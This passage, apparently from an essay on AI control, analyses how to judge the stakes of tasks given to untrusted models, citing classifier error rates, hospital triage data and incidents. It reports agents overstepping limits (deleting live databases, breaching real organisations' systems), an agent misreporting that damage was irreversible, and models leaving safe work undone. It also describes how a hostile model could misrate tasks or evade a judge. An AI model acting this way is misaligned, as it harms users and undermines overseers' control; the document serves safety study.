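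This may understate how well people would judge whole tasks. Someone who sorts tasks makes one decision where an approver makes dozens, so they can spend ten minutes on it. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, and a plan is much more like a task that hasn't started. However, people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the higher rate shows that they read plans but doesn't show that they judge the stakes correctly.

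The experiment has other limits. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and the planted commands were obvious to anyone paying attention. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often either side blocks safe ones. That omission matters because a judge can always catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each, and 6.3% of the sessions with human approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This difference supports the same conclusion, but users had chosen their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do riskier work. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers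 depend on). That advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure only if people review a few important actions much more carefully than the fiftieth request of the day.

### The trade-off between the two errors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls (single uses of a software tool by an agent) from the company's employees. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

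With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are harder to spot, the classifier's real miss rate is higher.

A company can choose whether to reduce missed dangerous actions or false alarms. Anthropic's classifier starts with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. On its own, this filter missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower stage then reconsiders the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. That trade-off suits Anthropic's product, which people would stop using if it kept interrupting them. An organisation that mainly wants to prevent an untrusted model from causing disasters might prefer the filter alone.

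In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. This is fairly encouraging for judging stakes, because the user's consent doesn't change the size of the loss. A judge that considered only how much damage an action could do might have caught most of these cases, but it would also have flagged many dangerous actions that users wanted.

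### Ambiguous requests

The classifier did much worse in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 routine system administration requests, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting a faulty service. The purpose was always clear, but many requests were vague about the target. One version mentions that a stale job "could use attention". The test environment contained similar items that belonged to other people or projects, and fixed rules determined which items each request covered.

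Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, a false alarm rate of about 20%.

Most of the gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They say the two rates are not comparable.

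Another part of the gap comes from a fixed rule that exempts routine edits to project files from auto mode's classifier. This exemption accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. Somebody had decided in advance that this whole category of action was low-stakes, which was wrong in this environment. A list of high-stakes settings can fail in the same way. The other 64 misses came from the classifier itself, which missed 70% of the 91 unsafe actions it evaluated.

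Requests to delete old stored files account for 78 of the 115 misses, but the miss rate on the other requests is still 64%.

Ji and colleagues also varied the stakes. When they moved a request from a low-impact system to a high-impact one, the share of unsafe actions the classifier missed fell from 88% to 75%, while the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35%. So the classifier responded to signs of higher stakes, but its block rate rose more for safe actions than for unsafe ones.

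The labels in this test aren't perfect, because another Claude model decided whether each action was unsafe. A person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. Anthropic has since improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether code is about to go to a private or a public site. The command to send the code is the same either way, and only the destination shows whether it's a leak. In Apollo Research's tests on artificial attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% before the changes to 7% after them.

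The miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81% depend heavily on how obvious the danger was, so a company can't average them. It has to find out how many of its own tasks resemble the clear cases rather than the ambiguous ones. Tasks are probably closer to the ambiguous cases when they are assigned, because nobody has settled the details yet.

### Single actions and whole tasks

Even perfect ratings of single actions would not be enough to rate whole tasks. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and judged that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

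That figure is the share of calls that are irreversible, which differs from the share of tasks that are dangerous. An irreversible call isn't necessarily high-stakes, since most emails can't do much harm. A task may also involve hundreds of calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one. The real share is probably lower, because irreversible calls tend to be concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that answers customers' emails makes many of them, while one that edits a draft may make none. The study can't determine the real share because Anthropic had no reliable way to link the calls into sequences.

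The ratings are rough. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, and Claude could not tell real use from tests. Anthropic recommends using its 1-to-10 scores only to compare actions with each other. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory got an average risk score of 4.8, and cryptocurrency trading by autonomous agents got 2.2, although nobody knew whether the trades had gone through.

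In a sample that researchers checked by hand, Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when there was none. This is a serious error when judging a task, because a model that wrongly assumes a person is supervising will rate the stakes too low.

Models give more consistent ratings when they have a definite scale. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) gave three models a seven-level harm scale based on whether an action was reversible, whether it affected other people, and whether it gave anyone new access. On 188 recorded runs of AI agents, half of them harmless, the models' ratings exactly matched those of a fixed program 86% to 97% of the time. When a rating didn't match, it was usually too high.

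But all three models missed every case in which an agent took one harmful step and then a worse one. They rated these runs by the worst single action they recognised. Only a few runs contained such a chain, and this is one author's study of one test environment, so the result needs repeating. It is still discouraging, because the models had a complete record of the agent's actions, while a judge that sees only the request has no sequence to examine. The stakes may also change after the task starts.

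### Knowing about a risk and recognising it

Models seem to be good at recognising risks from short descriptions. Tang and colleagues tested nine models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 328 risky runs by AI agents in a simulated environment. Given a short description of the situation and the action, every model recognised more than 98% of the risks. Given the full record of the run, including the user's instructions and each step, they recognised between 60% and 88%. When the researchers put each model in the agent's place just before the risky action, it acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

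The 98% score is less impressive than it looks because all the cases were risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The descriptions also included the dangerous action, for example that the agent deleted files without checking their importance. Someone judging that task beforehand would see only the request to free up disk space.

The drop between the description and the full record suggests that an organisation could improve its judgements by having someone write one sentence, before a task is assigned, about the worst thing the model might do with its permissions, and then asking the judge about that sentence. Tang and colleagues did something similar during the runs, using one model to summarise a proposed action in general terms and another to decide whether it was risky. This raised the share of cases in which a GPT-4o agent acted safely from 9% to 72%, whereas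 telling the agent to be careful raised it to 54%. Newer models may do better on all these tests, although among the models tested, the more capable ones were not noticeably better at acting on the risks they recognised.

### How well nurses sort patients

There is much more evidence from hospitals, where staff sort cases before they know how each will turn out. In American emergency departments, a nurse usually rates each arriving patient from I (most urgent) to V, using vital signs and the nurse's own judgement. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared these ratings with the care patients went on to need in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020.

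The nurses rated 3.3% of all visits too low (under-triage) and 28.9% too high (over-triage). Most visits were not critical, so the 3.3% does not show how often the nurses missed critically ill patients. They recognised 65.9% of those patients and missed about 34%, ten times the overall under-triage rate. The false alarm rate on the same measure was about 17%.

Some of these errors were unavoidable, because Sax and colleagues judged each rating by what happened later, and some patients get worse after they arrive. A judge of AI tasks will face the same difficulty. Other errors look more preventable. In about 12,000 of the visits that nurses rated too low, the patient needed concentrated dextrose, a sugar solution that treats low blood sugar. More than half of those patients were already taking insulin or a similar drug, and the hospital's records showed this. For an AI task, a comparable warning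 might be a note that the database has no backup.

Under-triage was also three times as common at some hospitals as at others, although all of them used the same scale. Ratings of children were worse in both directions. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* covered the same period and health system, and MDedge reports that nurses rated 7.4% of the pediatric visits too low and 58.5% too high. A company that measures its judge's accuracy on programming tasks should not assume the same accuracy on financial ones.

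Nurses have some advantages over someone judging the stakes of an AI task. They can examine the patient and ask questions, and they have a lot of practice. Patients also have little reason to hide a serious illness, whereas a hostile model would have strong reason to make a dangerous task look routine.

### What the error rates mean when high-stakes tasks are rare

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 tasks, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are high-stakes. If the judge misses 11% of the high-stakes tasks, it sends 110 of them to the untrusted model. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it also sends about 4,000 of the 999,000 ordinary tasks to the trusted side.

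These rates are illustrative. The 11% and the 0.4% come from two different tests of auto mode on single actions, and the 0.1% is an assumption. The table shows how the same million tasks would turn out at other rates from the studies above.

| Rates borrowed from | Miss rate | False alarm rate | High-stakes tasks given to the untrusted model | Ordinary tasks given to the trusted side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
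| The illustrative example | 11% | 0.4% | 110 | 3,996 |
| Auto mode's fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 66 | 84,915 |
| Both stages of auto mode | 17% | 0.4% | 170 | 3,996 |
| Emergency triage of adults | 34.1% | 16.6% | 341 | 165,834 |
| Auto mode on ambiguous requests | 81% | 19.8% | 810 | 197,802 |

Ordinary tasks are so common that even a tiny false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. In the illustrative example, the trusted side receives 890 high-stakes tasks and 3,996 ordinary ones, so about four in five of its tasks didn't need to be there, and it needs enough capacity to handle them. Using the fast filter alone would keep another 44 high-stakes tasks from the untrusted model, but it would also produce about 81,000 more false alarms.

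Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. A judge who labelled every task safe would be wrong about only 1,000 tasks in a million, compared with 4,106 for the judge in the example, but would give the untrusted model every high-stakes task the company has.

The 110 missed tasks also weaken the cap, because 11% of the tasks it should exclude get through. If there is a 1% chance that the model is hostile, the company runs a 1% risk of giving a hostile model 110 chances to do serious damage.

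Nagaraj and Lee recommend denying the untrusted model dangerous permissions, which protects the company even when the judge is wrong. The judge's mistakes then matter mainly for tasks like the safety experiment, where the model could do harm without those permissions.

### Why the untrusted model should not rate its own tasks

An untrusted model could deliberately misrate its own tasks, even though it is usually the most capable model available and may understand the work better than anyone else. The rates in the table don't account for this, because they all come from judges who were presumably trying to get the answer right. A hostile model could rate ordinary tasks accurately and call high-stakes tasks safe only when it was trying to obtain them. It would do well in any test it recognised. In the example above, it could then obtain all 1,000 high-stakes tasks instead of 110.

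If the model does the sorting, the result depends on its motives again, which sorting by stakes was meant to avoid.

Self-rating is a poor idea even when the model isn't trying to deceive. The agents that Tang and colleagues tested often took actions whose risks they could recognise when asked. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models acting as evaluators can favour outputs like their own. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the company restored the explanations and the results of tool calls, the classifier did worse on cases where Claude had overstepped.

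Having a separate copy of the model check for risk helps with carelessness, because that copy isn't busy finishing the task, but it doesn't help much with hidden aims, which both copies might share. The risk checker that worked well for Tang and colleagues ran on the same model as the agent it checked. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. The classifier's error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch a model that does.

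The rating should come from a trusted model or a person, as Shlegeris proposed. A weaker model may not understand what a difficult task involves. Tang and colleagues found that weaker models had more trouble recognising risks in a full record, though the trend was slight and noisy. A weaker judge can partly compensate by relying on facts that are easy to check, such as what the model doing the task can delete, whether a backup exists and who will act on the result.

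If the untrusted model reports that a task looks more dangerous than its rating suggests, the company can stop and have someone check the rating again, but it should never lower a rating on the model's word. A hostile model could raise false alarms to waste the staff's time, though staff would have a record of how often its warnings were wrong.

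## How a low-stakes task can become a high-stakes one

People can rate a task's stakes only on what they know when they assign it, so even a careful rating may later prove wrong. This can happen in at least four ways. The agent may meet an obstacle and take a more drastic step than anyone expected. The system it works in may have a connection that the assigner doesn't know about. Someone may later use the output for a higher-stakes purpose. Or several harmless pieces may combine into something harmful.

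Sometimes a task that seemed low-stakes was high-stakes all along. For example, a test database might also be the live one, which whoever judged the stakes could have found out by asking more questions. In other cases the stakes rise later, as when a colleague copies a rough estimate into a contract. More questions at the start would not have revealed that use, because nobody had thought of it yet.

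### The agent meets an obstacle

In April 2026, a Claude agent deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It had hit a barrier and decided that its only option was to delete a storage volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

Something similar reportedly happened at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. An engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, to fix a minor bug in a tool that shows customers their costs. Kiro chose to delete the production environment and rebuild it, and the tool was down for 13 hours in one of the company's Chinese regions. This account comes from an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, not from Amazon.

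A judge would have rated the bug fix by its goal, which was harmless. The agent chose its method later, and its permissions allowed a very destructive one.

### Severe harm from harmless instructions

An agent can also overreach without meeting an obstacle, because of a small ambiguity in the user's request. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*. They started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate an ordinary computer. For each task, a language model proposed harms that could plausibly occur and changed the instruction slightly to make them more likely. Other models checked that the new wording still sounded like a normal request, had a safe interpretation and didn't ask for the harm. This produced 361 altered instructions. An agent then carried out each one, and if nothing went wrong, a model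 revised the wording and the agent tried again, up to ten times.

In one case, a user wanted an agent to create an account with restricted access. After a small change in the wording of the request, the agent turned on password logins for the whole system, which made it less secure.

Claude Haiku 4.5 caused harm on up to 72.5% of the altered instructions for basic operating system tasks and 60.8% of those involving several applications. The rates for OpenAI's Operator were 81.6% and 67.8%. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, caused harm on about 86% of 120 randomly chosen instructions. Most of the harm was low or medium in severity, but an automated grader rated it high or critical for about 10% of the instructions given to Haiku and 15% of those given to Opus.

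An ordinary request is much less likely to go wrong than these rates suggest, because they come from a search that could try many wordings and stopped when one caused harm. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one revision. The grader also made mistakes, and three researchers who checked a selection of the cases it had flagged confirmed 79.5% of them.

The comparison with the original wording is more useful for deciding who gets a task. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues counted only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five trial runs. A company could reasonably have rated those tasks safe on that record, yet a slightly different request would have led to harm. The altered wordings often caused harm with other agents too. Seven agents were each given 117 instructions that people had confirmed caused harm with Haiku or Opus. Without further revision,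 35% to 54% of the instructions, depending on the agent, caused harm in at least one of three runs. Agents repeatedly deleted too much when given vague requests to clean something up.

### The environment has an unknown connection

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

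Lemkin had assumed that a mistake during development could damage only test data. "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database," SaaStr wrote afterwards. But Replit apps used one database for both development and live data, so any development task that gave the agent access to it put the live records at risk. The agent apparently ran the destructive commands in response to an obstacle, after its queries came back empty. With a separate test database, the same reaction would have destroyed only test records.

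The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it. An organisation should never rely on the agent's own word about whether damage is reversible.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models in their cyber security tests had reached the systems of real organisations. Both companies had misjudged the stakes of these tests. They believed the tests were isolated from the internet, which would have meant that a model could attack anything it found without harming anyone outside, and they ran the models with fewer safeguards than usual.

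Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems at three organisations, mostly in the belief that the systems were part of the exercise. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Both companies thought the machines had no access, and the instructions told Claude so. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

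The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 past runs. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, had affected real organisations, so even thousands of uneventful runs would have been weak evidence that the tests were isolated. Anthropic now warns that a test with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" when it isn't.

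OpenAI made a different mistake by overestimating how well its test environment would isolate its models. The environment did not give the models direct internet access, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out after the incident, but they got past the isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

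Both companies attribute the incidents to models trying to complete their tests, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Misjudging a task's stakes can therefore be harmful even when the model has no hostile aims.

### Someone reuses the output

For some time, copying an app on Replit could produce a new app that still used the original's development database. In 2026 Replit warned that some older published apps still depended on such databases. Their owners had to move to a new database by 8 June or risk downtime and permanent data loss.

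Suppose the owner of an app asks an agent to clear out old test records from its database. The owner rates the task as harmless, and for their own app it is. But the database has become more important because somebody else has built another app on it without the owner's knowledge, and the agent could wipe that app's live data.

An agent's work can become high-stakes when people put it to a new use. For example, an agent might write a rough script to estimate a department's spending for the next month. If the finance team later uses the script to decide how much the company can borrow, a previously harmless bug could cost the company millions, whether the agent introduced it by accident or on purpose.

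In these cases, the stakes rise after the agent has finished, so watching it more closely doesn't help. The person who reuses the work may not know that an untrusted model produced it, or how little anyone checked it.

### Harmless pieces combine

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session's page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. Mei's client record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The request is reasonable and neither page alone shows a problem, but the booking could hurt her.

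In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 scenarios like this one. Each is an office task of 10 to 12 steps in which the agent reads an email, fills in a form on another site and confirms. They made several versions of each scenario, including a safe one (with the hot tub at 32 °C, for example) and one where the user states the hazard in a single sentence. They tested 11 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and checked the site's log to see what the agent had confirmed.

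The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the hazard, the rates fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. These models completed at least 91.8% of the safe versions, so they could do the work and weren't refusing everything. Reasoning helped considerably, reducing the rate for Qwen3.8-Max, for example, from 91.6% to 47.3%. The warning had little effect on two agents trained specifically to operate computers, and one of them, OpenCUA-32B, still did harm in 71.6% of runs when warned.

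Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol did harm in at most 3.6% of runs. They also left much more harmless work undone, completing between 24.2% and 83.6% of the safe versions, depending on the model and its settings.

The general-purpose models opened the page containing the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the relevant pages together and asked whether to proceed, those using reasoning said the agent should stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful cases and 9% to 15% of the safe ones. Yet most of the harmful actions they went on to take were ones they had said should not go ahead. Tang and colleagues found the same gap in older models between recognising a risk and acting on it.

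Stating the hazard gave good results, but this is of limited use to someone assigning a task, because a person who already knew both facts would not have rated the booking as harmless. A general warning reduced harm much less. When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to check the screen for anything that made an action unsafe, its rate of harm fell from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning and from 50.0% to 28.3% with it. When the user named the hazard, the rates were 7.4% and 2.1%.

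The scenarios are artificial, and each model attempted each version only once per setting. Most of the harm would fall on one person, so it would be far smaller than the harm from stolen model weights. But the same thing could happen with larger stakes, for example if an agent sends a file that is harmless on its own to someone who has the part that would make it dangerous. In these scenarios the pieces are all within one task, whereas diffuse sabotage could spread harm over many tasks.

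### Predicting harm from the early part of a run

A second judge could revise the rating while the agent works. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called Vanguard to do this. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has set up a graphics program that depends on a particular driver version. For a later task, the agent plans to update the driver, which would break the earlier setup. The update looks routine unless the judge takes the first task into account and predicts how the update would affect it.

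At each step, Vanguard reads the instruction and the record so far and predicts in a few sentences what the agent will do next. It then uses the record and the prediction to label the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The agent is stopped only if the label is unsafe. Xiong and colleagues trained Vanguard on 75,180 examples from simulated runs, rewarding predictions that matched what happened later and helped it choose the right label.

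They then limited how much of each run Vanguard could see. The table shows the share of test cases in which the agent still did harm.

| Test set | No guard | First 25% of the run | First 50% | First 75% | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 14.1% | 7.2% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 20.0% | 17.3% | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 49.8% | 27.9% | 15.1% | 7.5% |
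| Average | 43.2% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

On average, Vanguard prevented about a third of the harm when it could see only the first quarter of a run, and about five sixths when it could see the whole run. With the whole run visible, average harm was 7.2%, and it rose to 12.3% without Vanguard's predictions. Giving Vanguard a summary of what really happened next lowered the 7.2% only to 5.2%, so some of the remaining errors came from misjudging events it had been told about.

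AgentDojo and AgentLAB test deliberate attacks by outsiders, which are rather different from ordinary tasks that go wrong. LPS-Bench is more relevant because it also includes harmless requests that can lead to harm if the agent plans badly. Almost half of its cases still ended in harm when Vanguard was given only the first quarter of a run. Xiong and colleagues explain that evidence of such risks often appears later. A supervisor also can't tell when a real run is a quarter finished, so these percentages are hard to turn into a schedule for checks.

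### Limiting what the task can reach

Replit responded to the deletion by separating development databases from live ones. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, so its changes do not directly modify live data. An agent that meets an obstacle may still do the most drastic thing it can, but that now means wiping some test records. Unlike Lemkin's eleven warnings, the separation limits the stakes even if nobody notices that anything has gone wrong.

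William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find that it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files from Dropbox, Tom's Hardware reports. The task would have stayed low-stakes if Claude had been able to change only a copy of the notes.

Limits make some tasks harder or impossible. A developer who wants to know why a customer's order failed may need that customer's data, and a bug that depends on unusual records may never appear in a test database. Someone also has to set the limits and confirm that they work. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before its tests, and monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the error sooner. OpenAI's problem is harder to fix because its models got past a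 barrier that was actually there. With a very capable model, a company should also ask how much harm could follow if the barrier failed.

A ceiling does little about reuse, because the output leaves the restricted environment when the task is done. It also still allows many harmful combinations. For example, an agent that is only permitted to make bookings can still book the wrong session for Mei.

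### Reassessing at set points

An organisation can also pause the agent and rate the task again, based on what the agent can now reach, what it has found out and who will use the result. It should do this before any irreversible action and whenever the agent needs new access or changes its plan. Scheduled checks aren't enough on their own, because a deletion that takes nine seconds can finish between hourly checks.

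Each check takes time, and frequent checks wear out the people who make them, as the falling catch rate among Claude Code's testers showed. Asking the agent itself takes little effort but is not very effective. When Zhou and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the page before the final confirmation and asked whether the action should go ahead, harmful confirmations fell by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. The model answered that it should stop in 29% to 45% of harmful cases when the important fact was on the client record in front of it, but only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact earlier in an email. A reviewer should therefore see the agent's proposed action alongside the important facts from the whole run.

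Someone must also act on what a check reveals. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Reassessment can address reuse only if it continues after the run ends. A company could label each output with the purpose it was checked for and require a new check before anyone uses it for something more important. This adds record-keeping, and it fails when an employee copies a few lines of code without the label. Checks during the run will also miss a connection the reviewer doesn't know about, unless the agent's activity reveals it.

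### Handing the task over midway

If a reassessment shows that the stakes have become too high, a trusted model or a person can take over the rest of the task. The company still gets the untrusted model's help with the early work, and needs a trusted model or its staff only for the dangerous part.

But whoever takes over has to understand the unfinished work and check it, since the untrusted model did it when a light check seemed sufficient. If an agent has completed 60 of 100 steps, reviewing all 60 may take more work than starting again, and the company then loses most of what it gained by delegating. Stopping can also be dangerous. A database halfway through a move to a new system may be less usable than it would be before or after the move.

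The untrusted model could decide when to hand a task back, but this can produce many false alarms. Claude Opus 5 almost never carried out the harmful actions in SEAM, but it stopped before finishing 24% to 33% of the safe versions. Staff who had to pick up that many ordinary tasks would have little time for the dangerous ones. A hostile model could also choose not to hand a task back when the stakes rose.

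A handover works best when the stakes rise gradually and someone who understands what is happening can see them rise. It is too late once the agent has responded to an obstacle by doing something irreversible, or once other people are relying on the finished work. The option of a handover would not have helped Lemkin, who believed his live data was somewhere else and so had no reason to take the task away from the agent.

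## Which tasks can be checked easily

Rating a task's stakes too low does less harm if someone tests the output before anyone uses it. A good enough test can even let a company give its untrusted model work where an undetected error would be very harmful. In the expected-loss rule, the test raises c, the chance of stopping sabotage in time, without the company having to learn more about the model's motives.

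### What a useful check requires

A check has to cover whatever could cause the loss, however easy and accurate it is. Suppose an agent prepares a company's monthly payments, and a program confirms that they add up to the right total. The program would not detect that the agent had replaced a supplier's account number with a thief's, because the total would still be right.

A check also has to finish before anyone relies on the output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for how people and AI agents should hand work to each other, and acknowledges that errors may come to light long after a task is marked complete. It proposes lowering the agent's reputation score when that happens. That may encourage an ordinary agent to be careful, but it doesn't undo the harm, and a model with hidden aims might sacrifice its reputation for one big success.

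The model must not be able to influence the check. It shouldn't write the tests, see the expected answers or have access to the machine that runs them. Repeated attempts also make an imperfect check less reliable. If a check misses 1% of bad outputs at random, the chance that at least one of 100 bad outputs gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A company should therefore treat repeated failures as a reason to stop the task. Attempts don't need to be limited for this reason if the checker never accepts a false proof.

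### From proofs to strategy

Tomašev and colleagues define a task's verifiability by how difficult and expensive it is to validate the result. They put mathematical proofs and formally verified code at one end, where the person delegating needs no trust in the agent. Open-ended research is at the other end, and it requires either an agent that people trust a great deal or a lot of expensive human oversight. Most work is somewhere in between, in roughly this order:

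| Kind of work | How people can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in a formal language | A program checks every step | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Code | Automated tests run it on chosen inputs | Anything the tests don't cover, such as weak security |
| Experiment | Someone else runs it again | Whether it was the right experiment |
| Proof in ordinary prose | Specialists read it | Errors the specialists overlook |
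| Open-ended research | Experts judge the methods and conclusions | Better approaches that nobody tried |
| Strategy | People debate it, then wait for results | Whether another plan would have done better |

The order depends on how much time and money a check takes, as well as how accurate it is. An experiment that took weeks to design but runs overnight is quick to repeat. A clinical trial takes about as much time and money to repeat as it did to run the first time, so it isn't easy to check, even though other people could replicate it.

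Tomašev and colleagues suggest repeatedly dividing any task that is too hard to verify until each part can be checked with an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test. In the AI company's safety experiment, tests can cover the code that scores the model's answers, and a colleague can rerun the statistics. But someone still has to decide which questions to ask and which runs to discard, and dividing the task further doesn't make those decisions easier to test. Parts that each pass their own checks may also do harm together, as happened with the spa booking.

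A single job can include tasks from both ends of the table. *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* (Chawla, Singh and colleagues) used six AI models to rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations. The models scored each task from 0 to 5 for the extra risk of using AI and, separately, for the time or money saved after subtracting the effort an expert would spend catching errors. Average savings scores by occupation ranged from 2.70 to 4.13, while average risk scores varied more, from 1.50 to 4.16.

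Only 1 of the 74 high-risk tasks had high savings, compared with 39 of the 74 low-risk ones, as we would expect if high-risk work is also hard to check. Most of the high-risk tasks were in cyber security. One example is coordinating the monitoring of networks for intrusions, where a human reviewer may not notice a subtle error in time.

AI models assigned these scores, and human experts verified only some of them. The risk score also combines the difficulty of checking with the size of the possible harm, so it doesn't measure checkability alone. Chawla and colleagues predict that better models will make fewer accidental mistakes, but that the risks from deliberate attacks may persist or grow. If so, a company will still need checks for some tasks even when its model is very competent.

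### Mathematics with and without formal proofs

Mathematical results are easier to check when they come with formal proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on old problems, each with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean allows an author to leave a placeholder for a missing step, but Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs contained none.

The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised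 14 other manuscripts.

Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the ones without a Lean proof, some of which may contain serious errors.

Producing an average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Checking one without Lean can take much longer. Infobae reports that one specialist couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A proof in ordinary prose may therefore stop counting as an easily checked task when a model can write it faster than a person can check it, even though the proof is no harder to check than before.

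Lean doesn't catch every error. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, some of the October revisions corrected statements and hypotheses, and a computer can verify a proof perfectly without establishing that it proves the theorem people care about. This matters more if the model writes both the formal statement and the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool that does both, AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math. As with the lemma, someone other than the untrusted model has to confirm the statement, but this is still less work than checking the proof by hand, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

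### Code and its tests

OpenAI took unusual care over the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and kept 500. A fix counted as correct if it passed tests that the model couldn't see.

Many of the tests were still bad. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is 16% of the benchmark, without counting any flaws in the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit.

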